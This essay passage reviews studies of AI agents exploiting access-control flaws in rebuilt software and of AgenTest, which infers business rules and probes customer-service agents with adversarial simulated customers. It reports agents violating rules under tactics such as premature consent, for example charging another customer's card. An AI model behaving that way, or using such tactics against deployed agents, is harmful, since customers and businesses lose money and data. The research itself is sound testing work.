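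The best independent evidence on real software comes from *Discovery or Memorization?* by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026). They rebuilt 132 flaws from public security advisories as test applications, and changed product names, web addresses and other clues so that agents couldn't simply recall the advisory. Six agents attacked every application twice, once with only the running software and once with its source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. A hidden check recorded whether the agent had caused the forbidden effect.

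Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.1 percent of attempts. The six agents averaged 11.1 percent without the source code and 18.1 percent with it. Together, they found 63 of the 132 flaws. An agent got credit only for finding the flaw described in the advisory.

Many of the 132 would be access-control flaws by OWASP's definition. In one, an ordinary user of Graylog, a log management program, could create an access token for an administrator. The software checked that the user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for. The agents did 11.7 percentage points better on access-control flaws than on the rest, and 11.9 points worse on workflow flaws. They found none of the flaws that depended on interpreting the context, but the published rates imply that there were only six of these, too few to conclude that agents can't find them.

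Yang and colleagues also examined all 1,353 failed attempts. The most common cause was that the agent hadn't worked out which rule applied, which accounted for 34.6 percent of failures overall and 59.1 percent for Opus 4.8, the strongest of the six. On Gitea, a site for sharing code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but didn't recognise that a collaborator with read-only access shouldn't be able to get an unpublished release. Opus 4.8 worked this out from the running software alone. In other failures, agents lost track of their own tests. One agent deleted the login key it was supposed to attack from a second account, so there was nothing left to test.

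These results support the view that finding the rule is often the hard part, but they may understate what agents can do with better information. When Yang and colleagues restored the product names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.3 to 40.8 percent. Only 4.9 percent of the remaining failures happened because the agent didn't work out the rule. Some of the improvement came from remembering known vulnerabilities, which agents referred to in 24.2 percent of these attempts, but they also remembered how the products were supposed to work. A company can tell a testing agent how its own product is supposed to work, though it would have to write down whatever the model couldn't have learned in training.

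More time and money helped little. Yang and colleagues chose ten of the unsolved flaws and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Only 8 of 139 completed attempts succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the successes. Safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so its ability at this task remains unmeasured. Bug-bounty programmes could provide evidence from live products if they published which reports came from agents and separated access-control flaws from violations of business rules.

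### Inferring the rules

One argument against needing a human tester for this work is that most rules leave evidence. The shop's rules are in the assistant's instructions, the tools have descriptions, and past orders show how the shop normally treats customers. Researchers used such evidence before language models existed. *Refunded but Rewarded* describes early research that inferred the expected workflow from a running program's behaviour, and other work that looked for mismatches between a program's design and its code. Language models can also read ordinary prose and apply general knowledge about how businesses work.

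In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this for AI agents. The program extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then has a language model suggest others that a business of that kind would expect. It discards suggestions that depend on information the application doesn't have. It turns each remaining rule into one or more precise cases that specify the situation, the customer's request and what the agent must or mustn't do.

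Rules with several exceptions need some logic at this stage. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation if any of the conditions C₁, C₂, C₃ or C₄ holds, for example because the customer booked within the last 24 hours or has insurance that covers the reason. To test whether the agent refuses a forbidden cancellation, the program needs a booking for which all four conditions fail:

not (C₁ or C₂ or C₃ or C₄) = (not C₁) and (not C₂) and (not C₃) and (not C₄)

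A booking that fails only one condition for cancellation might still be legitimately cancelled, so AgenTest searches the test database for a suitable booking or alters one. A simulated customer then asks to cancel it. Code checks the tool calls and records where possible, and a judge model assesses the rest.

Quan and colleagues ran AgenTest on the airline, shop and telephone company from τ²-bench. It produced 551 rules, and human reviewers judged 88.0 percent of them correct. All the rules from tool descriptions were correct, compared with 91.2 percent of those from the agents' instructions and 80.6 percent of those based on general knowledge. The 66 errors included a ban on delivery to post-office boxes that had no basis in the documents, and a ban on duplicate items that one tool explicitly allowed.

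AgenTest found violations of 89 rules when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when they ran on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three other testing methods together found 26 and 49, respectively. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, straightforward requests from the simulated customer exposed violations of only 6 rules. The rest came from tactics such as consenting before the agent had explained the details, or narrowly missing a condition.

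Many of the broken rules weren't written anywhere:

| Violation | Rules broken, DeepSeek | Of these, unwritten | Rules broken, Qwen | Of these, unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on another customer's data | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Used an invalid or unsupported value | 43 | 31 | 46 | 28 |
| Did something forbidden in the situation | 13 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Skipped a required check or confirmation | 12 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
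| Transferred the customer wrongly | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Said something unsupported or left something out | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 45 | 121 | 44 |

In one example, a customer called Alice asked the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent did so and charged Bob's credit card. AgenTest had inferred that the airline would expect only the owner of a reservation to change it, although no document contained this rule. A person therefore doesn't have to supply every unwritten rule.

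However, over 80 percent of the unwritten rules in the table concern invalid values or other customers' data. Most companies would probably want both kinds of rule, so they are the easiest to infer from general knowledge. Only four or five prohibit an action because of the particular situation, which is closer to the voucher rule. The results are good evidence that a program can find common-sense rules, but weaker evidence that it can find a rule that only one company has.

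AgenTest also mostly tests one rule at a time. It missed 20 violations on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 25 on Qwen-3.8-Flash that the other methods found, most of them in long conversations where the customer wanted several things, such as a new booking and compensation. The voucher trick combines two requests in a similar way. But AgenTest looks for rules that cover several calls, such as a limit on compensation for one incident, so it might well find the trick if the shop's instructions included the voucher rule.

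In about 60 percent of the runs with a violation, the database ended in a state that an agent following the rules could also have produced, so the final records alone were not enough to identify the violation. For instance, an agent that changes a booking before the customer agrees can leave the same records as one that waits for agreement. A program can catch some of these cases from the order of messages and tool calls, but in others it has to interpret what the customer said. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, human reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that AgenTest reported, or 82.6 percent, compared with at most 46.5 percent for the other methods.

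### Rules that aren't in the documents

The airline, shop and telephone company in these tests are fictional, so no manager can confirm that an inferred rule is what the company wants. The reviewers could judge only whether a rule followed from the documents or made sense for such a business. Yang and colleagues used real software, but they chose published flaws with available fixes, so people had already decided that the behaviour was wrong. Neither study tests unwritten company rules that an outsider wouldn't expect.

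Past behaviour can reveal some of these rules. If the shop has never refunded an opened box of tea in 5,000 returns, a program could reasonably suggest that the shop doesn't allow such refunds, but perhaps nobody has asked for one. And if clerks have been approving refunds that they shouldn't, the program will learn their mistake as a rule.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) describes similar errors in agents that learn from their own memories. An agent that has given full refunds for lost parcels may start giving them to customers who signed for the goods. It may also treat a few small refunds as a general policy of paying minor claims without investigation, which invites abuse. A testing program that learned its rules from such an agent's history would classify those refunds as normal.

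The simplest remedy is to have the program generate rules and the owner correct them. AgenTest produced about 184 rules per agent. At a minute each, an owner could review them in about three hours, far less work than writing them from scratch. The review would catch most of the invented rules, but the owner might not notice missing ones. A program could help by generating questions about specific cases, such as whether a customer who returns half of a late order may keep the voucher. The owner may never have considered this, so there may be no existing rule to find.

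Exceptions need a similar process. Suppose a test produces 40 conversations in which the assistant gave an upset customer more than the usual refund. Two managers could separately decide which refunds were acceptable. If they agree on 28, those decisions could serve as examples for a judge model. The owner would have to settle the other 12, because no judge could match both managers on those. The shop would also need to revise the examples periodically, since the owner might be less generous after a month of false complaints.
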